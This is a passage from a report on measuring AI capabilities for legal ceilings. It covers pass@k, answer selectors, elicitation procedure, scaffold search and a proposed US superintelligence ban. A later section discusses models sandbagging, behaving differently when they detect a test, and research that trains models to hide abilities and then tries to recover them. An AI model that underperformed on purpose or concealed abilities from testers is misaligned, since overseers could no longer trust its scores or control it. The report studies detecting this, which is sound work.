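where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%, whereas putting the observed rate of 20% into the simple formula gives 67%. The tester does this for each task and then averages. Chen and colleagues recorded 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

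Repeated attempts help only if they differ. Testers can make them more varied by raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A tester who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then reuses it for a hundred will probably understate what the model can achieve in a hundred attempts.

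### Two models that both score 10%

Suppose model A succeeds one time in ten on every task, while model B always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the others. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. At k = 20, A scores 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and B still scores 10%. A 50% ceiling would allow both models if the law counted single attempts, but only B if it counted 20. (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, use the same contrast with 50% in place of 10%.)

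Real models fall between the two. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every task is equally hard for the model, so applying the formula to a test's average score gives an upper limit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated from the measured rate on each problem that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

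SRE-Bench, a current cybersecurity test, shows the same unevenness. It asks a model to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%, so it must have had almost no chance of solving a large share of them. A legal ceiling of 60% on this test would allow Sol if the score counted one attempt but prohibit it if the score counted four.

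The number of attempts can change which of two models scores higher. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. This training samples a few attempts at each problem and reinforces the successful ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct approach can disappear. The trained model may then score higher than its predecessor at k = 1 but lower at k = 256.

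Very large values of k create a different problem, because pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of getting right, even by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random on each attempt would score about 97% at k = 100.

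A proposed measure called Cover@τ is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. It can distinguish between models with almost the same pass@1. On maths problems unlike those in training, two versions of the Qwen model, trained with methods called GRPO and GSPO, had pass@1 scores of 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO version solved more of the tasks at least a fifth of the time (22.7% against 20.3%), but the GSPO version solved more of them at least four-fifths of the time (15.4% against 12.0%). A law concerned with what a model can do reliably could set its ceiling on a measure like this, with τ at 0.8.

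### What the selector adds

Repeated attempts help most where a program can recognise a correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed this on a large scale. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of the bugs. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

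On MATH, by contrast, no program was available to check answers to the word problems. The share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the answers with majority votes and a reward model (a model trained to score answers), but with the best method, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, because a common wrong answer outvotes it.

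A proof checker is close to the ideal selector. If the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the user can run the model many times and keep any proof the checker accepts, so pass@k measures what the user can achieve in practice.

A test suite is less reliable. It accepts a faulty program if the tests miss the fault, and Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different results on the same repair. The user often doesn't have the tests either. The tests for the leap-year repair exist because somebody has already fixed the bug and specified the correct behaviour. Someone with a new bug would have to choose among the 250 repairs without such tests, so the 56% overstates what they could get from the model.

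*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts remains without the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. The paper's selector used language models as judges, first to reject weak repairs and then to compare the rest in pairs. This selection raised the score from 67.0% to 76.4%, an increase equal to 78% of the possible gain. The whole procedure cost roughly a dollar per task.

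More attempts would have added almost nothing, since 16 attempts produced a correct repair on only 79.2% of the tasks. Some bugs seem to be beyond every system so far. Iyengar found 26 of the 500 tasks that none of 175 submitted systems had solved.

Other recent gains range from small to large. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open models, reports that choosing among three parallel agent runs added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro. On part of BrowseComp, the web-search test, it recovered about 70% of the possible gain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues raised the score on difficult MATH problems from 48.8% to 71.2%; a perfect selector would have reached 75.0%. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, a majority vote chose wrongly 24.7%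 of the time and a trained selector 3.1% when the 32 answers included both right and wrong ones. The flat line that Brown and colleagues found on MATH was therefore due partly to the selectors of 2024 and partly to the task itself.

The result also depends on the information available to the selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of repairs by Qwen3.6-27B and changed only the information given to the judge choosing among them. With access to the code repository, the judge recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%, and the final score rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

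### Selectors that make mistakes

Even a small checker error rate greatly reduces accuracy when most attempts are wrong, as the drop from 77.2% to 53.1% in Hou's experiment suggests. Suppose only one of a question's 32 answers is right. A checker that errs 10% of the time accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right only about 27% of the time.

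Iyengar gives an exact formula for a selector that accepts or rejects each attempt and then submits one of the accepted attempts at random. For a single task, the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the selector accepts it at all. Take the model that repairs the leap-year bug 5% of the time, and a test suite that accepts every correct repair but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then a is 0.05 and s is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975. Twenty attempts give a 45% chance of submitting a correct repair, down from 64% with perfect tests. No number of attempts can raise it above a/s, which is 51%.

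Getting more judgements doesn't always help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of all the wrong answers. Iyengar found that using nine judgements instead of one changed the MATH-500 score by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the extra judgements added 4.8 points with 64 attempts. A different selector, which combined the scores of many models, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, where a single judgement did better. A regulator can't assume that a selector that works on one test will work on another.

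A selector's error rate can also change when the model changes, so a legal ceiling cannot treat it as fixed. In Iyengar's data, the original tests for Chen and colleagues' programming problems accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A program that passes is still more likely to be correct if it comes from a strong model, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the weak models' accepted programs were wrong.

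False acceptances also become more common with more attempts. The model solves the easy tasks early, so by the fiftieth attempt mostly hard ones remain, and answers that pass on those are more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where human experts rechecked answers that a program had accepted. Stroebl and colleagues examined four models, assuming that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, even if computing cost nothing, and it would be zero if the harm were great enough.

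### When many attempts measure danger

Pass@k with a large k is a fair measure of danger if an attacker loses little by failing and can easily recognise success. Writing an exploit for widely used software often meets both conditions. An attacker can install a copy, run each candidate against it in private, and see whether it gives control of the machine. Failed attempts use only computing time, and nobody else learns of them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time is then nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds, as long as the attacker can make a hundred attempts.

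Repeated attempts help less in an attack on a live network, because a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has an even chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, so pass@1 is a much better guide here than pass@20.

Success can also be hard to recognise. A model might give 20 sets of instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure, only one of them correct. A beginner couldn't tell which to follow, and trying them all would take months and a lot of material. An expert might reject most of them at a glance. Pass@20 therefore overstates what the beginner could do, but may be roughly right for the expert.

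The danger can be greater than whole-task scores suggest if the user can check each step. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand, and the chance that at least one of five complete attempts succeeds is 0.5%. But if the user can tell whether each step worked and allows up to five tries at it, the chance of finishing is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or 73%, for no more work than the five complete attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, though their experiments mostly test the choice among finished answers.

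### What a rule must state

A ceiling has to specify the number of separate attempts at each task and how their results are combined into one score. "At most 60% on SRE-Bench, with four attempts" could mean the average score of the four attempts, the share of tasks on which at least one succeeds, or the score of the attempt that a selector picks. The number of attempts should also reflect their price, which differs between models. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved more bugs than one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price.

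If a selector picks the answer, the rule must specify the selector as exactly as the model, including its version, its instructions, and the files and tests it can see. The tester should measure how often the selector accepts wrong answers from the model under test. In pass@k, the grading program is the selector. The rule should state this, because the score reflects what users would get only if they can recognise a correct answer as well as the grader can.

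The rule must also specify who has access to the selector. If it governs products, the tester should use the selector the seller supplies, even if the developer keeps a better one for internal use. If it governs what others could build, the tester should use the best selector those people could plausibly obtain. That selector may rely on information the tester lacks, such as the private code repository of a company whose employee misuses the model. For tasks such as exploit writing, attackers can check the results themselves, which gives them a nearly perfect selector, so the ceiling should apply to pass@k at the number of attempts they could afford.

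## Deciding how hard to search for better performance

A tester can't try every prompt, tool, scaffold and selector, so the search for a better score has to stop at some point. If it stops too early, a dangerous model may score below the legal ceiling. If the tester keeps trying new scaffolds and reports the best result, luck alone can put a harmless model over it. A sound procedure guards against both errors by using separate tasks for the search and the final score, and by deciding in advance when the search will end.

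### From the reference scaffold to the final score

The tester first divides the tasks into sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three sets with no tasks in common: two to five tasks for first experiments by hand, 70–80% for comparing prompts, settings and scaffolds, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. The tasks in the last set are held out, meaning that nobody sees them while preparing the model or the scaffold. The Network calls tuning on the tasks that supply the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

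Those percentages are a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small tests. If a test has 100 tasks and the tester holds out 25, the score of a model that solves about half of those 25 has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to show whether the model is over a 60% ceiling. The Network notes that the number of tasks in the tuning set matters more than its share of the test. With 500 tasks, a tester could tune on 150 and keep 350 for the score, reducing the standard error to less than 3 points.

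Next, the tester runs the model in a reference scaffold on the tuning tasks to get a baseline. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for a pilot study and a report of the changes that didn't help as well as those that did. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on an older, well-understood model to see whether the score is reasonable.

Then the tester reads the failed runs. Suppose the model finds the leap-year bug, describes a repair and waits for approval. Nobody is there to answer, so the run ends without a repair. The tester adds a sentence telling the model to finish the work without asking, reruns the tuning tasks and records what changed. The tester then does the same for the next most common cause of failure.

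A tester with hundreds of failures to read can start with tasks that the model solves in one scaffold but fails in another, because the fault may well lie in the set-up. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR looked for tasks on which the vendor's scaffold did far worse than METR's own, and discovered that its scoring code was rejecting correct answers.

### Sorting the failures

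METR's 2024 guidelines distinguish spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs, where an obvious fix for one task could cause trouble on others. Each calls for different treatment.

| Kind of failure | Example | During tuning | On the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model does part of the task and suggests that somebody else finish it | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, or count a success |
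| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or decide to patch each case | Patch it only if the tester decided to do so during tuning |
| Real | The model loses track of its goal | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Count a failure |

The same kind of failure can be spurious in one model and real in another. If a model always underestimates how much text a task will take, adding a sentence to the prompt may correct it. If it guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, no single sentence will help, and METR classes the failure as real. A failure is also more likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.

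Some failures are harder to classify. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had ticked off its to-do list. Removing the list might fix this run but harm longer tasks, so this is probably a trade-off. In another task, the model used most of its limited queries in a script that never printed the results. That looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, though a warning about the limit might have prevented it. Such judgements can decide a score. METR therefore wants a written explanation for every failed held-out run, so that an outsider can check the classification against the transcript.

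METR's permission to fix failures on held-out tasks seems to conflict with the rule against tuning on them. The conflict is small if the tester repairs only faults in the set-up, but even these repairs can change whether a model is legal. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 held-out tasks, and such faults caused 9 of its failures. Counting those 9 as successes gives 61%, which may be too generous, because a repaired run can still fail for another reason. If the tester reruns them and 5 succeed, the score is 57%, so the repairs would put the model over a 55% ceiling. The tester should rerun these tasks where possible and report the score both before and after the repairs.

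### When to stop

METR's stopping rule depends on which failures the tester has addressed, not on the score. The tester must first fix or patch every spurious failure on the tuning tasks. The search can then end when the tester has addressed every major type of failure, or has addressed the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. The number five is arbitrary, but a rule of this kind prevents a developer from stopping as soon as the score is comfortably low, and prevents a tester who wants a high score from continuing until they get one. As a further safeguard against artificially low scores, METR treats it as evidence of gaming if excluding or rerunning runs makes the score significantly lower.

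The tester also needs to know whether the token budget was large enough. METR plots the score at each level of token use, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. The curve shows whether the score is still rising. A sudden rise at the very end can mean that the agent rushed to submit before its budget ran out. Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million.

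All of these rules must be written down before the results come in. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they start working with the model. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

In 2024 METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its procedure in about a month, though it expected repairing failures to take a lot of labour. METR asks the testers to finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later try to prove them wrong, which gives a regulator some way to tell good testers from careless ones.

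### The luck of the best result

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, advise anyone interested in a model's maximum ability to run it in several scaffolds and take the best result. This is sensible, but the result will be too high unless the tester chooses the best scaffold and then runs the model in it again for a new score. The same problem affects the best score across reasoning efforts.

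Suppose each of ten scaffolds gives the model a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The number of tasks solved varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 50 + 1.54 × 5, or about 58%, although every scaffold's true success rate is 50%.

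| Equally good scaffolds tried | Expected best score on 100 tasks | Expected best score on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 55.6% |

If the legal ceiling is a score of 55% on a 100-task test, this model would exceed it by luck about 14% of the time with one scaffold. It would exceed it with at least one of the ten scaffolds about 77% of the time.

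Testing on held-out tasks removes this bias. If the tester picks the winning scaffold on the tuning tasks and then runs it on new ones, the scaffold's expected score is 50% again. But if the tester rejects a low held-out score and tries the second-best scaffold on the same tasks, they become tuning tasks too.

The bias is smaller when results are more predictable. If the model always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the rest, every scaffold scores exactly 50%, so picking the highest score adds no bias. A tester can estimate the bias in a real test by running one scaffold several times and multiplying the standard deviation of its scores by the same factor, 1.54 for ten scaffolds.

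### What effort has bought

Before models learned to reason and use tools during training, improvements added after training often helped a great deal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C needs the improvement to reach a certain score, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

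Toolformer, for example, was a small model given extra training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, the extra training therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while using only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some required much more computing to use. Having a second model choose among 100 solutions, for instance, multiplied the compute needed to run the system by about 200.

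These estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results and each applies only to particular tasks. They also don't carry over to current models, because developers have since built several of the techniques into training, and a model can't gain twice from the same improvement.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it would have got with better elicitation. In the paper's simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Some of the 29-point difference would not carry over to other coding work, because the leading scaffolds are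 often tailored to the test, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing test cases. Picking the best leaderboard entry favours lucky scores, but on a test with 500 tasks, luck could explain only a few of the points.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they forecast a smaller gap, 55% against 66%. They think this is probably because far less effort had gone into raising Cybench scores. A small gap can therefore mean either that more elicitation would help little or that few people have tried it.

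An older cybersecurity result shows how much a test can understate a model's capability when testers make little effort to improve its performance. In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory fault. Barnett and Thiergart report that a new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised this to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Under a ceiling of 50%, the model would have passed the original test even though it could exploit every fault in the set.

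### Letting models search

A tester can let a model do part of the search by reading its own failures and rewriting its scaffold. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested how well this works on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model wrote a scaffold from a minimal starting point, played five games with it, received the scores and records, and revised the code. It did this twice. The model also played 20 held-out games with every version but received no feedback from them. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts each, produced 27 lineages of scaffolds.

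GPT-6 Astra's scaffolds scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, while others stayed at zero. On average, the two revisions raised the score by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the true average gain could be zero. Scores on the held-out games rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. Before the revisions, scores on the two sets of games were similar (26.1% and 24.5%), so harder held-out games can't explain the difference in gains.

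No model chose to keep its existing scaffold, although the rules allowed it. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead selected the version with the best development score from each lineage, the average held-out gain rose to 4.5 points and the number of lineages that got worse fell from 12 to 5. They devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, a tester should keep every version of a scaffold and not assume the latest is the best.

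Lehmann and Vahdati also ran one finished scaffold ten times on the held-out games and found a standard deviation of 4.0 points. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would look about 6 points better than it was.

Two rounds of revision clearly left room for improvement. Claude Opus 5's own scaffolds averaged 40.0% on the held-out games. With Tycho, a scaffold developed with human guidance, the same model at the same effort scored 100% on every public game. Tycho's designers used all the public games to choose their final version, so its 100% is not a held-out score, but luck or overfitting could hardly explain a 60-point difference.

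Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that researchers who reported success with automated search didn't check whether making more attempts would have worked as well for the same effort, and measured the gains on the tasks used for the search. Wang and colleagues corrected both problems on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each method five rounds. The table shows average scores for three models. When the models could see the test results, a task counted as solved if any of the five rounds solved it.

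| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five successive scaffolds | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Automated search raised scores when test results were available, but plain repetition raised them more. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the new scaffolds were themselves any better. They ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold on another 10 and tested it on 34 held-out tasks. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but not a large one.

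The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3. The agents rewrote their scaffolds while playing each game, which raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%, with the same limit of 2,000 actions per game. These scores show what a model could achieve if it could adapt its tools as it worked, which a user could also let it do. Each scaffold was tailored to one game, so the scores aren't evidence that any of these scaffolds would help elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less to gain because a command line is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

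A tester who uses automated search to find a better scaffold should compare that scaffold with repeated attempts at the same cost. If repeated attempts do as well, the tester has no reason to credit the new scaffold with the improvement.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

The elicitation gap has almost disappeared for the strongest models on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol needed a human-guided scaffold, one of those Lehmann and Vahdati list, to go from 38.3% to 100%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with only its developer's memory features. Astra may still need extra scaffolding on harder tasks.

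Liu and Han's steady scores for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest the same is true of coding tests. Starace's results on GAIA suggest the opposite, and Starace warns that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. It might sometimes grow, because Davidson and colleagues noticed that some techniques start to work only once a model is large enough. A stronger model can then gain from a method that didn't help its predecessor.

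Nobody seems to have tracked the gap over time on a fixed set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard doesn't have enough data over time to show whether scaffolds have improved or how much further they could improve. Until someone collects that data, a tester shouldn't assume that a newer model needs less elicitation.

### What people could get and what the model might do

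How hard to search also depends on the danger the ceiling is meant to prevent. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get a model to do by prompting it, training it further or building a scaffold around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do in use if its real work brings out behaviour that the test didn't.

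For the first purpose, the test team has to be better than the people the law is meant to stop, as Barnett and Thiergart also argue. A team of 100 full-time specialists probably has more people and more skill than all lone terrorists combined. The team can't match everyone who works on AI in public, but it can read the same published methods as the terrorists. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the test as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, even if a new test reveals a danger.

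A model might do worse in a test than in use even if no outsider is trying to misuse it, so comparing skills doesn't answer the second question. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also be reluctant to do harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would work when another method would work better. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, the agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training a model to copy the experts could make it perform worse.

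Further training on the dangerous task can remove underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. The first condition is hard to guarantee when there are few tasks. If a tester trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, a model that underperforms on only one of the ten may never do so during training, because that task may be among the other five.

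Reading transcripts may not reveal that a model is holding back either. The International Network warns that models can behave differently when they detect a test, and that a model may detect one without mentioning it. Better prompts and scaffolds are therefore most useful for a ceiling aimed at misuse. A ceiling aimed at what models might do on their own also needs evidence that the model wasn't holding back during testing.

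### Recovering hidden abilities

Evaluators can test whether a search would find a hidden ability by hiding one on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal known abilities, then tried to bring them out again. It used two kinds of model, one designed to resist elicitation more strongly than the other.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training) recovered the abilities of the more resistant kind. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester can do it.

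These results don't give a success rate for real cases, because an ability that researchers have hidden may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model conceals for other reasons. They do show that a prompt which works on multiple-choice questions may fail when the model has to write code, and most agent tests are more like writing code. Outside testers who can only send prompts through an API are at a disadvantage, because they can't use the one method that worked there.

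METR suggests using models like these to check the test procedure. If the procedure misses an ability the tester knows is there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If it finds the hidden ability in nine out of ten such models, the tester has at least a rough basis for assuming the 90% success rate that, by Kaur's arithmetic, is required before a failure counts as strong evidence.

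### When the search stops paying

Suppose a tester tries 20 changes in a row and none helps. If changes of this general kind each have the same independent chance of helping, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance is below 14%. After 60 failures in a row, that upper limit drops to about 5%. A flat search curve is therefore good evidence that more of the same work would be wasted.

A flat curve from one kind of change is much weaker evidence about other kinds. A tester who had only reworded the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo might have seen a flat curve near 5% on the buffer overflows, because no rewording supplies the tools and working method of a new scaffold. The curve can also flatten too early if the tester tries techniques one at a time and some work only in combination. The tester should therefore try several kinds of change, including fine-tuning where possible, before stopping because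 the curve is flat.

Even a broad search covers only methods that somebody has thought of, so it can't supply the upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart say tests lack. The 20 failures aren't evidence about a method that somebody invents next year, because that method doesn't come from the same pool of ideas.

Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for future methods with a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures below the level of ability considered dangerous. If 60% on a test is dangerous, for example, the measures might begin at 45%. That 15-point buffer would have been too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and no practical buffer would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous ability may appear without the weaker signs that a buffer relies on.

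Retesting can catch some performance gains that a buffer doesn't cover. When a new scaffold or training method substantially raises one model's scores, the regulator can have testers try it on the other models that passed, starting with those closest to the ceiling.

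## What existing rules say about test conditions

Existing laws, bills, codes and company policies take four approaches to test conditions, and the approach determines how far a developer must search for better performance. Some rules don't specify any conditions. Some set a standard of effort, such as "state of the art". Some require the tester to match what foreseeable users could do with the model. Others cover the capabilities the model could easily gain through modification, as well as those it already has.

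### A US bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the best example of a rule tied to possible modification. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

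The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. An inspector can work out how many operations were used from the training records, so the pause doesn't depend on test conditions such as the prompt or scaffold. But training compute doesn't reflect abilities added later, such as Toolformer's use of tools.

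The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across "a broad range" of fields or tasks. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

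That summary has no legal force, and press accounts of the introduced bill describe the definition a little differently. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions modification. These differences could matter in court. For example, a system that equals people in 30 of 100 fields might match them across "a broad range" without beating them in most. The phrase about modification is therefore better read as an example of how a legislature might write a ceiling than as settled statutory text.

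The summary's definition does not specify the test conditions c, the tasks T or the limit X in the formula S(m, c, T) ≤ X. The definition uses the word "exhibits", and a system exhibits an ability if it succeeds under any one set of conditions. A prosecutor could therefore look for the strongest scaffold, and a developer could reply that nobody uses the model that way. The definition's words about modification strengthen the prosecutor's position because they cover abilities that the system has not yet shown.

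### Whether a new scaffold modifies a system

The summary refers to a "system", not a model. If that means the model together with its scaffold, replacing the scaffold clearly modifies the system. If it means the trained network alone, a developer could argue that replacing the scaffold changes only how the network is used, since the weights stay the same.

Either reading could extend the ban to a model's scaffolded abilities, but they differ on who would be responsible. Suppose a company sells access to a model that is below the human level in every scaffold the company has tried, and a customer builds a scaffold that takes it above that level. The customer has developed a banned system, because the model and scaffold together have the banned capabilities. If adding the scaffold also counts as an easy modification, the company's original system was already banned too.

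Raising the reasoning effort or rewriting the prompt hardly looks like modifying the system, because the user is choosing among options it already offers. A court would probably say that the system exhibits whatever it then does. Fine-tuning is the clearest case of modification because it changes the weights. Scaffolds, tools and memory features fall between these cases, and they account for many of the largest score differences in recent tests.

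The word "easily" could refer to money, time, skill or access, and a modification can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. Memory features that take almost no effort to turn on raised GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Tycho, the scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 to 100% on the public games, was much harder to develop. But once somebody publishes a scaffold, others can copy it in minutes, so a modification that only a specialist team could make one month may be easy for anyone the next.

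That creates a difficulty for people who already have the model. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill's prohibition on systems with certain warning signs also covers possessing them, funding them and using them internally. If a rule that broad also covered easy modification, a new scaffold posted online could make every existing copy of an open-weight model illegal, even though nobody had changed the copies.

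The summary doesn't say who decides what counts as easy. The new department would be the natural choice, since it would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, advised by a board of AI experts. It could define "easily" in its rules, for example to cover any change that a competent programmer could make in a week for less than $10,000. In a criminal case, though, a jury might have to decide. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and US courts tend to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. That would weaken the ban in the cases where the scaffold determines whether a system is banned.

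Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, notes that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer who stops testing because they know a better scaffold might take a model over the limit could therefore be reckless. Penalizing recklessness may encourage elicitation even if the law has no testing standard.

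### Warning signs without test conditions

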